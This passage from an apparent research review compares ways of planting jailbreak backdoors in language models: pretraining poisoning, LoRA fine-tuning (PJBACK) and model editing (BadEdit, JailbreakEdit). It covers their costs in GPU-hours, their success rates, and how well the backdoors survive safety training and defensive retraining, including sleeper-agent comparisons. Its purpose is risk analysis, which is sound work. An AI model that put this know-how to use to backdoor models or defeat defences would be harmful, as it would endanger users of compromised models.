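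The attacker also has to wait for a crawler to collect the text, for someone to assemble a dataset, and for the developer to train the model, give it safety training and release it. Collecting the COYO-700M dataset alone took nearly a year. While waiting, the attacker can't correct a mistake or choose which company uses the text. Fine-tuning an open-weight model gives a result the same day, and the attacker can try again if it fails.

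### Whether the backdoor survives safety training

The most direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset and trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on it. After they fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe conversations and then applied DPO, the jailbreak trigger did not make the models measurably less safe. The poisoned text totalled 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the later study.

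A backdoor that causes garbled output survived the same treatment. Some poisoned models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger, and the effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The 250-document study planted this kind of backdoor, so its count can't be used to estimate how many documents a lasting jailbreak needs.

The jailbreak may have failed partly because the models were weak. When the trigger was present, they often produced incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little pretraining couldn't answer a harmful request coherently. The researchers leave open whether a more capable model with enough poisoned data would keep the backdoor. They also contrast their result with earlier experiments on "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived safety training. Those backdoors were planted by fine-tuning a finished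 model on large amounts of malicious data, which an attacker who can only post text on the web can't do.

Safety training also has an advantage against jailbreaks in particular, because it trains the model to do the opposite of what the attacker planted. Souly and colleagues tested this with their language-switching backdoor as a stand-in, training the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. In the Pythia model, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 corrective examples brought the rate below 30%. This agrees with Sanderson and colleagues' finding that clean preference training disables a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pretrained models through realistic safety training.

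Newer results are less reassuring for behaviours that later training doesn't contradict. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that triggers a harmful computer command instead of a jailbreak. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned them into agents that operate a computer. The later training was clean and included fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences and reinforcement learning. The largest model still issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts with the more effective of two kinds of trigger.

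That figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8% would produce that figure. That may be enough for an attacker who needs the command to run once, but not for one who wants a model that reliably answers harmful questions. The rate rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, so tests on small models may understate the risk to large ones.

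With the weaker trigger, the largest model averaged 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also tried that trigger with only 2,500 poisoned documents, and the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. This was a single run, and results varied a good deal between runs. The documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues garbled the output of every model they tested with that amount, but they tested before any safety training, whereas only a trace of Hu and colleagues' backdoor remained after the full course of it. Hu and colleagues also point out that their command is a fixed string, and that nobody yet knows whether a behaviour the model can't simply memorise would last as well, which leaves the question open for jailbreak backdoors.

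## Fine-tuning an open-weight model: the cost of the run and the cost of the search

An attacker who posts poisoned text has to wait for someone else's training run. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model controls the data, the training and the number of attempts, but also pays for them. The main recent example is PJBACK, the persistent jailbreak backdoor that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026. (A different Zhang led the 2024 study of poisoned pretraining data.)

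### A backdoor from 193 examples

PJBACK fine-tunes the model with LoRA on 193 examples. Each example combines three conversations: an ordinary request with a useful answer, a harmful request with a refusal, and the same harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer. The first two teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

In a conventional backdoor, the trigger changes the reply from its first word. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when a defence disabled such a backdoor, the trigger also had much less effect on how the model began its reply. They therefore trained their models so that replies with and without the trigger start alike and diverge later. They treat this as a correlation that suggested the design and don't claim it explains why defences work.

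They attacked six recent models, and two older ones for which other researchers had released backdoored versions. The table gives the success rate with the trigger before and after a defender retrained the model on 300 clean examples.

| Model | Success rate with the trigger (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.7 | at least 95.2 |
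| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| GLM-4-32B | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Llama-2-7B (older) | 98.6 | 91.4 |
| Mistral-7B (older) | 91.4 | 92.8 |

The average before retraining is 93.9%. The paper also gives an average of 96.5%, but that covers only the first three models. The scoring was fairly strict, because a judge model counted a reply as a success only if it contained detailed harmful content. However, the 208 test prompts came from the same public collection as the training data, so success on less similar requests could be lower. The results also come from a single random seed, so it is unclear how much they would vary across training runs.

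Without the trigger, the first three models complied with 0.5% to 1.4% of harmful prompts, compared with none for the clean versions. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers used only about 1,200 of its questions, so a one-point difference could be chance. They report only the figures in the table for the three largest models, so it is unclear whether the 70-billion-parameter model kept its refusals and its general ability. Both matter to an attacker who wants other people to trust the model.

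### Survival after further training

The same retraining on 300 clean examples cut the success rate of a conventional fine-tuned backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 95.2% to zero, but lowered PJBACK's by only half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also tried five other ways of disabling the backdoors in this model, including deleting weights that seemed unimportant and storing the weights at lower precision, and PJBACK's success rate stayed above 96% each time. The conventional backdoor also survived some of these methods, with a success rate of 97.1% after the reduction in precision, so its main weakness was further training.

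The result also depends on the model. After retraining, an older backdoor with a long trigger fell to 14.4% on Llama but remained at 97.1% on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, where PJBACK fell to 85.6%. Other defences did remove the older backdoor from the Qwen model.

More retraining eventually works against PJBACK. On Llama, increasing the number of passes over the clean data reduced the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 85.6% and then to 4.3%. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.2% before any retraining to 38.1% after the longest run. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing the backdoor means sacrificing a good deal of the model's ability. That may be too pessimistic, because even the shortest retraining lowered the score by about five points, which suggests that training repeatedly on 300 examples is a damaging way to restore safety. None of their defences used more than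 about 700 examples. Souly and colleagues removed a conventional backdoor with 100,000 clean examples, and nobody has reported testing PJBACK against retraining on that scale.

A defender who knew exactly how the backdoored replies began could reduce the success rate to 4.3%, and one who also knew the trigger could reduce it to zero. Both defences lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by about five points. An ordinary user who downloads the model would not know the trigger or how the backdoored replies begin.

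PJBACK's persistence came from the design of its training objective, not from a larger training run. When the researchers removed one term from the objective, the backdoor still worked on 96.2% of prompts at first, but retraining eliminated it. With other settings for the same objective, the backdoor still worked on between 78.9% and 94.7% of prompts after retraining. Finding a good design takes trial runs, but once someone has found one, a lasting backdoor need not cost much more to train than one that disappears.

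### Comparison with earlier backdoors

The two older models allow a comparison with Rando and Tramèr's poisoned feedback and with "sleeper agents", backdoors that survived safety training in earlier experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested released copies of both models instead of training them again, so the comparison doesn't show what the models cost to make.

The new test measures how often one of Rando and Tramèr's final models complies with harmful prompts, which their paper does not report. With the trigger, the model complied with 26.9% of them, compared with 98.6% for PJBACK on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The defences did not remove the older, weaker backdoor, and its rate afterwards was slightly higher, between 28.4% and 38.9%.

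The sleeper agent, a reproduction by other researchers, had a success rate of 93.2% before retraining and 92.0% after, which agrees with the original finding. Two of the other defences reduced the rate to zero, so surviving one kind of defence is poor evidence that a backdoor will survive others. PJBACK's rate stayed between 88.9% and 92.8% on the same Mistral model, but the comparison isn't exact because the sleeper agent was tested on only 88 prompts about code and computer security.

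### The cost of one run

Zhang and colleagues report a training time of 762.5 seconds, a little under 13 minutes, on Nvidia A6000 hardware. They do not say which model they trained or how many cards they used. The success rate listed beside the time is 98.6%, the same rate they report for their two smallest Llama models. If they used one card, the run took 0.21 GPU-hours.

The training-time estimate from the first section makes this plausible. Even if every conversation had been the maximum length, the run would have processed about 900,000 tokens, which takes 5 to 24 minutes depending on the assumed GPU speed. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about 8 to 80 cents.

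The researchers also trained a version that was harder to detect. One defence looks for signs of a trigger by comparing a model's replies, and it caught the original backdoor almost every time once it examined enough of each reply. It missed the new version even when it examined five times as much text as usual, which made the check several times more work. The new version took 761.0 seconds to train, no longer than the original, and worked on 96.2% of prompts.

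There is no reported time for the 70-billion-parameter model. If time grows in proportion to size, the same run would take about 1.9 hours.

### The cost of a search

These figures apply to an attacker who already knows what to train on and how. Muhamed and colleagues measured the cost of finding this out for an attacker with much less control, who can add only a handful of poisoned examples to data on which someone else trains the model. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal.

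To find strong sets of examples, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of several hundred random sets and recorded how probable the attacker's chosen reply became. They then trained a small language model on these records to predict from a set's text how well that set would work. They used this predictor to rank half a million new sets, tested a few of the most promising with fine-tuning runs, added the results to the records and repeated the process.

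A search with 1,500 fine-tuning runs takes about 76 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, which costs $75 to $150 at the cloud prices Muhamed and colleagues assume. The runs take about three minutes each and account for 75 of those hours. With 16 GPUs, the search finishes in about five and a half hours.

The three-minute runs use a small clean dataset and short training. A full-scale run takes about 40 minutes, so 1,500 of them would take 1,000 GPU-hours. The researchers instead trained the predictor on small runs, then tested only about ten sets at full scale, for a total of about 82 GPU-hours. The table compares the result with random choice on the full-scale task. The middle column gives the best of 120 random sets, which take about as many GPU-hours to test as the whole search.

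| What the trigger should produce | Average random set (%) | Best of 120 random sets (%) | Set found by the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed refusal | 20 | 58 | 80 |
| A fixed computer command | 29 | 49 | 69 |
| A phrase agreeing to a harmful request | 34 | 48 | 58 |

Only the last row resembles a jailbreak, and the search gained least there, beating random trials at the same cost by ten percentage points. A reply counts as a success if it contains the agreeing phrase, whether or not a harmful answer follows. These figures therefore don't measure how often the model would have given useful help, and a rate of 58% here is weaker evidence than the same rate under PJBACK's stricter scoring.

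Part of the search can be reused for other models. The researchers trained nine other models on sets chosen for the Llama model, without searching again. For the agreeing phrase, the best of ten chosen sets was more effective than the best of ten random sets on six of the nine. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will use can therefore still benefit from searching on a different one, though not reliably.

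The search also works without access to the weights. Muhamed and colleagues used a paid fine-tuning service to attack Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, using two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones. After 200 trial runs, they found a pair that produced the fixed refusal 72% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs. Each run took about ten minutes of processor time, or about 33 hours in total. Muhamed and colleagues did not try to make this model comply with harmful requests.

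An attacker who holds the weights has less need for this kind of search. The attacker in the full-scale experiments could add five to nine examples to about 900 or 1,000 clean ones. Someone who controls the whole dataset can use 193 examples, as PJBACK does, and doesn't have to find the best five.

That attacker may still need to search for a training method that suits the model. On Gemma 4 12B, the conventional backdoor reached a success rate of only 1.4% and the long-trigger backdoor 22.0%, although both exceeded 95% on Llama. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety training may be more resistant to these methods. The older methods may also have needed different settings for this model. Either way, an attacker who used one of them could pay for a completed training run and get no working backdoor. Trying again is affordable, since 76 GPU-hours would cover about 360 runs of the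 same length as PJBACK's, not counting the tests.

### The cost of the research

Developing the search method cost far more than using it. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that their reported experiments took 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and that earlier, unreported experiments roughly doubled the total. The table prices every GPU-hour at one to two dollars, but the hours come from different processors, so the comparison is approximate.

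| Work | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One PJBACK run, assuming one card | 0.2 | less than $0.50 |
| One full-scale run by Muhamed and colleagues | 0.7 | $0.70 to $1.30 |
| One search with 1,500 small runs | 76 | $75 to $150 |
| The reported experiments | 5,000 to 8,000 | $5,000 to $16,000 |
| All experiments, including unreported ones | about 10,000 to 16,000 | $10,000 to $32,000 |

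One search takes less than 2% of the computing used in the reported experiments. Later attackers don't have to repeat the research, because the paper describes the method and the researchers released their code, though not the poisoned sets or the backdoored models. They still have to run a search if their model, trigger or target is different.

Zhang and colleagues give no total cost for PJBACK, but it must be many times the cost of one run. Their main comparison, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, tests five backdoors once before any defence and once after each of six defences. That makes 35 rounds of 208 prompts, not counting the tests on other models. Neither group estimates the cost of the researchers' time, which could easily exceed the cost of the computing.

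### The claim of hours to weeks

The reported times for a single LoRA run that fine-tunes a backdoor into a model of about 8 billion parameters are about 3, 13 and 40 minutes. The common estimate of hours to weeks is too high for such a run. A model with 70 billion parameters probably does take hours, but these figures give no reason to expect weeks.

The claim fits a search or a research project better. On one GPU, 76 GPU-hours is just over three days, and the experiments that Muhamed and colleagues reported would take seven to eleven months, or two or three weeks on sixteen GPUs. A beginner might also spend weeks assembling data, fixing errors and testing failed versions, even if the final run took minutes. Neither study measured how long a beginner would spend on this work.

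A model edit that takes seconds is faster than a fine-tuning run that takes 13 minutes, but the advantage is much smaller than a comparison with weeks suggests. If the fine-tuning figure includes trial runs, the editing figure should include them too.

### Costs that small datasets and LoRA don't remove

Small datasets shorten the run, and LoRA reduces the memory needed for gradients and running averages, but the computer still has to hold the original weights in memory. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take 140 gigabytes, so the model doesn't fit on one 80-gigabyte processor.

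Testing doesn't get faster either, because the time it takes depends on how many replies the model has to write and how long they are. In Muhamed and colleagues' runs, measuring the success rate raised the time from about 3 minutes to 10 at small scale, and from 40 minutes to about 3 hours at full scale. Their search avoided most of this extra time by relying on the probability of the chosen reply and measuring success only at the end. They used probability because most random sets had a success rate at or near zero, which gave the predictor little to learn from; the time saved was incidental. An attacker who skips these tests saves most of the run's time but won't know whether the backdoor works.

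Using very few examples can also increase the number of trial runs an attacker needs. In one small-scale experiment, researchers built a poisoned set by adding the best available example each time. The success rate was zero with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. When they doubled the clean data and kept the chosen sets fixed, success fell to zero under one training procedure but was still up to 71% with some random seeds under another. An attacker who holds the weights can avoid much of this uncertainty by using more examples, since a few hundred more add only minutes to the run.

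Some attacks are expensive because of what they train the model to do. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that appear safe until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data, with no trigger word needed. Before fine-tuning, their attacked 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly less than the clean model. After separate fine-tuning runs on each of four ordinary datasets, the attacked model complied with 55.5% to 94.7% of harmful requests, and the clean model with 11.0% to 42.7%.

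To achieve this, the attacker has to simulate the user's fine-tuning during the attack, with dozens of simulated steps for every real one. Using fewer steps saves time but weakens the result. In a version of the attack that inserted advertising, using ten times as many simulated steps raised the success rate after fine-tuning on medical questions from 0.9% to 40.1%. Gloaguen and colleagues say they couldn't test models with more than 3 billion parameters because of the computing required.

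## BadEdit: the first measured comparison of editing with fine-tuning

BadEdit was the first method to plant backdoors by model editing. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the time, memory and data it required with those required for fine-tuning. On one model, the edit took two minutes and fine-tuning took more than two hours, mostly because fine-tuning used more data.

### How an edit changes one fact

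Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part that works on one token at a time. It turns the model's current state for the token into a list of numbers called a key, multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get a second list called the value, and adds the value to the state. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* treats W as a store of facts. In a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the key for the last token of his name stands for him, and the value carries information that leads to the answer "basketball". To make the model answer "baseball", the editor changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

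The new W should still give the old values for all other keys. One matrix usually can't meet every demand exactly, so the editor minimises the total squared error over the old pairs and the new one. This problem has a closed-form solution, which means that a formula gives the answer without trial and error. For a single new pair it is:

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀ (C + kkᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to add to W, k is the key and v is the new value, so v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the one W gives now. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ means matrix inverse. C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the old keys. Nobody can list every key a model learned in pretraining, so the editor estimates C from sample text. Estimating C is the setup step that Gupta and colleagues timed.

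The formula assumes that W is already the best fit for the old pairs, so WC equals the sum of each old value times the transpose of its key. The edited matrix must be the best fit for the old pairs and the new one together, which requires (W + Δ)(C + kkᵀ) = WC + vkᵀ. Subtracting W(C + kkᵀ) from both sides leaves Δ(C + kkᵀ) = (v − Wk)kᵀ, and multiplying on the right by the inverse of C + kkᵀ gives Δ.

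This example uses keys with two numbers, though real keys contain thousands. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The key to edit, k, is (1, 0), and its new value, v, should be (0, 1). Then v − Wk is (−1, 1), and kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ is (½, 0). Multiplying them gives a Δ with rows (−½, 0) and (½, 0), so the edited W has rows (½, 0) and (½, 1).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
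|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with the edited key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), partial overlap | (1, 1) | (½, 1½) |

The output for (0, 1) stays the same because that key does not overlap with the edited one. The output for the edited key moves only halfway to its new value because the old statistics and the new pair have equal weight here. If C were a ninth as large, the edited key's output would be (0.1, 0.9). Giving the old pairs less weight makes the edit more effective but protects the model's other knowledge less. The output for (1, 1) also changes because that key overlaps with the edited one. In a real model, an edit about one athlete can alter answers about similar athletes in the same way.

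The formula needs a new value v, which is a single list of a few thousand numbers. The editor adjusts this list by gradient steps until inserting it into the model produces the wanted answer, which takes a few dozen steps for each example. The formula then changes millions of weights in one calculation. Fine-tuning instead calculates a small change to the weights again and again as it goes through the data. In BadEdit's main comparison, fine-tuning went through 67,349 examples three times, or about 200,000 training passes. Finding the values for 15 examples and their counterparts without the trigger takes roughly a thousand passes, although each of these processes several versions of the text.

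### From a fact to a trigger

A trigger can appear in any sentence, and the words around it change its key, whereas a person's name produces a fairly stable key. BadEdit therefore takes keys from 15 texts that contain the trigger and links them all to the attacker's chosen output. It also makes edits that keep the correct answers for the same texts without the trigger. Applying all these edits at once caused them to interfere with one another, so BadEdit applies them in small batches.

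Li and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, edits it and shares it as if it were unmodified. The attacker needs no access to the original training data and can write the 15 examples or take them from a public dataset. Larger models seem to need more examples. With 5 to 11 examples, attacks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded considerably more often than attacks on a 13-billion-parameter model, though 15 were enough for both.

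In its main experiments, BadEdit used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both already old when the paper appeared. It tested four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news by topic, stating a person's native language, and giving an opinion on a subject.

### The reported costs

The table compares BadEdit with two fine-tuning methods, one that trains every weight and one that trains only a few layers. Success means the trigger made the model give a film review the attacker's chosen label. The last column gives the score on an unrelated reading comprehension test, on which the clean GPT2-XL scored 44.5 and the clean GPT-J scored 55.6.

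| Model and method | Examples | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) | Success with the trigger (%) | Score on the unrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, all weights | 67,349 | 7,780 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT2-XL, a few layers | 67,349 | 4,649 | 47.9 | 99.8 | 37.9 |
| GPT2-XL, BadEdit | 15 | 120 | 10.4 | 100 | 44.3 |
| GPT-J, all weights | 67,349 | 16,190 | 70.0 | 99.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-J, a few layers | 67,349 | 13,355 | 54.0 | 99.1 | 41.4 |
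| GPT-J, BadEdit | 15 | 380 | 31.6 | 100 | 55.5 |

BadEdit was 65 times as fast as full fine-tuning on GPT2-XL and 43 times as fast on GPT-J. It barely changed the models' performance on the unrelated test, while full fine-tuning lowered it by more than a quarter. BadEdit's times don't include the time needed to collect the statistics in C, because the researchers used ready-made ones.

The difference in monetary cost is small. All the experiments ran on a single A100, so the full fine-tuning runs took 2.2 and 4.5 GPU-hours. At one to two dollars an hour, the longer run costs $4.50 to $9.00, and BadEdit's edit of the same model costs 11 to 21 cents. An individual who can rent a processor with enough memory could afford even the slowest baseline.

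### The comparison with equal data

Fine-tuning took hours in this comparison because it used the whole film-review dataset, about 4,500 times as many examples as BadEdit used. The paper also reports results for GPT2-XL fine-tuned on less data.

| Method on GPT2-XL | Examples | Time | Success with the trigger (%) | Loss on the unrelated test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 2.2 hours | 99.4 | 29.0 |
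| Full fine-tuning | 1,500 | 0.5 hours | 97.4 | 26.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 150 | 0.2 hours | 89.5 | 27.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 15 | 200 seconds | 73.7 | 24.9 |
| BadEdit | 15 | 120 seconds | 100 | 0.4 |

BadEdit was only 1.7 times as fast as fine-tuning when both used 15 examples. Cutting the fine-tuning data from 67,349 examples to 15 made fine-tuning 39 times as fast, so the difference in data accounts for most of the 65-fold gap in time (39 × 1.7 is roughly 65).

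Even the remaining 80 seconds may have little to do with the methods. Thirty texts of 50 tokens each come to 1,500 tokens. By the estimate in the first section, one training pass over them takes a 1.5-billion-parameter model 0.14 seconds, so a hundred passes would take 14 seconds. The paper doesn't break down the 200 seconds, but probably either most of that time went on overhead such as loading the model, or the processor was running far below its capacity.

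When both methods used the same amount of data, the more important difference was in the quality of the results. With 15 examples, fine-tuning succeeded 73.7% of the time and lowered the model's score on an unrelated task by a quarter. Its results on the other tasks varied widely. On GPT-J, its backdoor worked on 95% of film reviews but never on news topics, while BadEdit's worked every time on both.

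The opinion task is the closest of the four to a jailbreak, since the model has to write a reply. Fine-tuning on 15 examples made GPT-J respond negatively to 95.5% of prompts with the trigger, almost the same as BadEdit's 96.9%. But fine-tuning also changed the sentiment of replies to prompts without the trigger for 73% of topics, compared with 2% for BadEdit. It had taught the model to be negative in general, so the backdoor would have been easy to notice.

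But full fine-tuning on 15 examples is a weak baseline, because it lets every weight change in response to very little data. None of the fine-tuning methods in the paper used LoRA. PJBACK, which does use it, took about 13 minutes and reportedly did little damage to the models' general ability. BadEdit took a little over 6 minutes on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The processors differ, but this roughly twofold gap better indicates how much time an attacker saves today than the 43-fold one.

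BadEdit's advantage in memory is more robust than its advantage in speed, because using fewer examples doesn't reduce the memory that full fine-tuning needs for the weights. LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning, but the researchers didn't measure how much of BadEdit's advantage would remain against it.

### Timings from editing facts

Experiments on harmless facts also show that editing isn't always faster. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changing 10,000 facts in GPT-J took 29 minutes with fine-tuning and 7.4 hours with MEMIT, the editing method on which BadEdit builds. Finding the new values took 6.5 of those hours because the program handled one fact at a time, though the researchers say it could process many in parallel. MEMIT was more accurate, however, getting 96.7% right in a test of 10,000 real facts, compared with 69.6% for fine-tuning.

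Later work suggests that fine-tuning did poorly in such comparisons partly because of how researchers applied it. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues found that earlier studies often trained a model on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Training on the whole set repeatedly, as ordinary training does, raised one method's success on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.3% to 99.7%. They then trained only a small part of the network, because changing all the weights had damaged the models' general abilities.

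The corrected fine-tuning method took less than a second per fact on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with about 9 to 11 seconds for MEMIT. After 3,000 edits to the Llama model, fine-tuning had a success rate of 99% and left the model's average score on five general tests almost unchanged. MEMIT had a success rate of 26% and reduced the average score by more than half.

To choose which part of the Llama model to train, the researchers first had to fine-tune each of 160 locations separately. The test also involved thousands of edits, many more than a backdoor needs, and its targets were facts rather than backdoors. It therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on 15 examples could match BadEdit, though it does suggest that the quality gap in 2024 reflected the choice of baseline as well as the strengths of editing.

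### Survival after further training

BadEdit's backdoors often survived later fine-tuning on clean data. After training on the full set of clean film reviews, the trigger still worked every time on GPT2-XL and 89.3% of the time on GPT-J. On the opinion task, training on a general set of instructions reduced the trigger's success rate from about 97% to between 82% and 84%. The backdoors that fine-tuning had planted with 15 examples mostly disappeared. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the 2026 survey, still describes BadEdit as robust to later fine-tuning.

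That description may not apply to newer models. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) edited facts with MEMIT and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. The table shows the share of edits that worked before and after fine-tuning, for batches of 100 facts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 80.0 | 81.2 | 58.4 |
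| GPT-J | 99.1 | 98.0 | 88.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.0 | 22.7 | 76.3 |

Cheng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT2-XL and GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama-2. BadEdit tested whether its backdoors survive fine-tuning only in the first two models. Backdoors may behave differently from edited facts, because BadEdit ties the trigger to its output in many contexts, but survival in two older models is still weak evidence about a modern one. Cheng and colleagues also found that training only the edited layers removed more edits than training the whole model, though the model learned somewhat less from the new data. A defender who doesn't know which layers the attacker edited can train only some of the others, but this removed somewhat fewer edits.

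A backdoor planted by fine-tuning may be just as hard to remove by ordinary retraining as one planted by editing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the backdoors in 17 models still had an average success rate of 99% after one pass over clean data. An automatic repair of the weights, with a clean model for reference, however, lowered the average to 14%. On 14 of the 17 models, it brought the rate below 10% without much harm to accuracy or fluency.

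### Fixed outputs and models without safety training

In three of BadEdit's four tasks, the model had to give one fixed answer whenever the trigger appeared. In the fourth, only the opening of the response was fixed. Fixed outputs suit editing, which links a key to a particular value, but a jailbreak has no fixed answer.

In BadEdit's tests, the backdoor usually kept working when the researchers changed the wording of the prompts. But when they replaced the attacker's chosen label for a negative review with another word of similar meaning, the attack's success rate without worked examples in the prompt fell from 100% to 61% on GPT2-XL and 58% on GPT-J. The edit had linked the trigger largely to one word and only partly to its meaning.

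Editing tests can also overstate how well an edit works when the model writes its own answer. Many give the model the correct beginning of an answer and check only whether it predicts the next token. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), MEMIT's success rate on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model was between 93% and 100% in the usual tests and between 55% and 80% in more realistic ones. This gap matters more for a jailbreak, where the reply may have to run to several paragraphs.

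GPT2-XL and GPT-J also had no safety training, so the edits had no refusals to overcome. In the paper's smaller tests on Falcon-7B and on Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, success ranged from 92% to 100%. These were base models, which developers had not yet trained to hold conversations or refuse requests.

Li and colleagues, a different group, ran BadEdit's code on chat models for the BackdoorLLM benchmark. On the opinion task with GPT-2, the trigger raised the rate of negative replies from 38% to 90%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 45% without the trigger and 41% with it, so the backdoor had no useful effect. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the trigger raised the rate from 44% to 51%. The attack worked better on Llama-2 when the task was to classify film reviews or news topics, with success rates of up to 89%, but these tasks again required the model to output only a fixed label.

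The benchmark paper attributes the weaker results to model size, on the theory that larger models store information more redundantly. Size can't be the whole explanation, because BadEdit had worked on the opinion task in base Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Chat and safety training may make a model harder to edit. The benchmark also kept BadEdit's original choice of layers to edit, although the BadEdit researchers had chosen different ones for Llama. An attacker may therefore need to search for new settings on each model, and the 120-second figure doesn't include that setup work.

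*BadEdit* acknowledges that it studied relatively simple targets and left longer, more complex answers unexplored. *DualEdit* (2025), which presents a rival method, tested BadEdit as a jailbreak on models with safety training. With the trigger, BadEdit's success rate was between 46% and 67%.

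## JailbreakEdit: a backdoor in seconds, and the setup time left out

BadEdit was most reliable when the trigger had to produce a fixed output. Chen and colleagues designed JailbreakEdit for the harder case, in which the model has to answer any harmful request. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They report that it plants a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model in 15.64 seconds, but the edit depends on statistics that can take hours to collect.

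### Why an agreeable first word isn't enough

Chen and colleagues tried a simple way to turn a factual edit into a jailbreak, treating the trigger as the subject of a fact and agreement as the answer. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with MEMIT and with ROME, an earlier method that edits one fact at a time. The edited model often agreed but then gave no harmful answer. A model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so the harmful request still affects the reply after the first word. Chen and colleagues explain the failure as a conflict between training to follow instructions and training to stay safe. An edit that determines only the first word doesn't resolve that conflict for the rest of the reply. *DualEdit* reports the same problem in other editing attacks and calls the return to refusing "safety fallback".

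Chen and colleagues also ranked the tokens most likely to begin a reply. After the ROME edit, a word of agreement came first, but a word that commonly opens a refusal came second. After JailbreakEdit, the top tokens were ways to begin an answer.

JailbreakEdit calculates both the key and the value differently. It averages the trigger's key over prompts on many forbidden subjects, so that the edit doesn't depend on one sentence. It then searches for a value that makes several agreeing openings likely, instead of one fixed word. A value that suits many openings is meant to represent answering the request in general.

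A single calculation then changes one matrix in one layer. The formula is close to BadEdit's, except that the edited key must produce the new value exactly. In the two-number example from the previous section, its output would be (0, 1) instead of the compromise (½, ½). The formula still needs C, the statistics on the keys that the edit should leave alone.

### Success with and without the trigger

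Chen and colleagues tested the edited models on 1,174 harmful prompts from three public collections. A classifier sorted the replies into six kinds, from outright refusal to direct compliance, and only direct compliance counted as success. The table gives the overall success rates for the smaller of two versions of the attack, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Clean, without trigger | Edited, without trigger | Edited, with trigger |
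|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 11 | 63 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 21 | 20 | 76 |
| Vicuna-7B | 40 | 48 | 87 |

Success with the trigger ranged from 61% to 90% across the individual prompt collections. The 90% comes from Vicuna, which already complied with about 40% of the prompts before the edit. Overall, the attack added 47 percentage points on Vicuna, less than the 53 on Llama-2 and 55 on ChatGLM2. Vicuna also became more compliant without the trigger, by 8 points overall and 16 on one collection, which a buyer could notice by comparing it with the original model.

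JailbreakEdit's published tables don't show how often the clean models complied when the trigger was present. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, adding a trigger word to the prompts raised a clean Llama-2-7B model's compliance by about 5 points. The same effect could account for some of JailbreakEdit's gain, though 5 points would explain only a small part of it.

The edit did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores changed by at most 2.2 points across four models, with or without the trigger.

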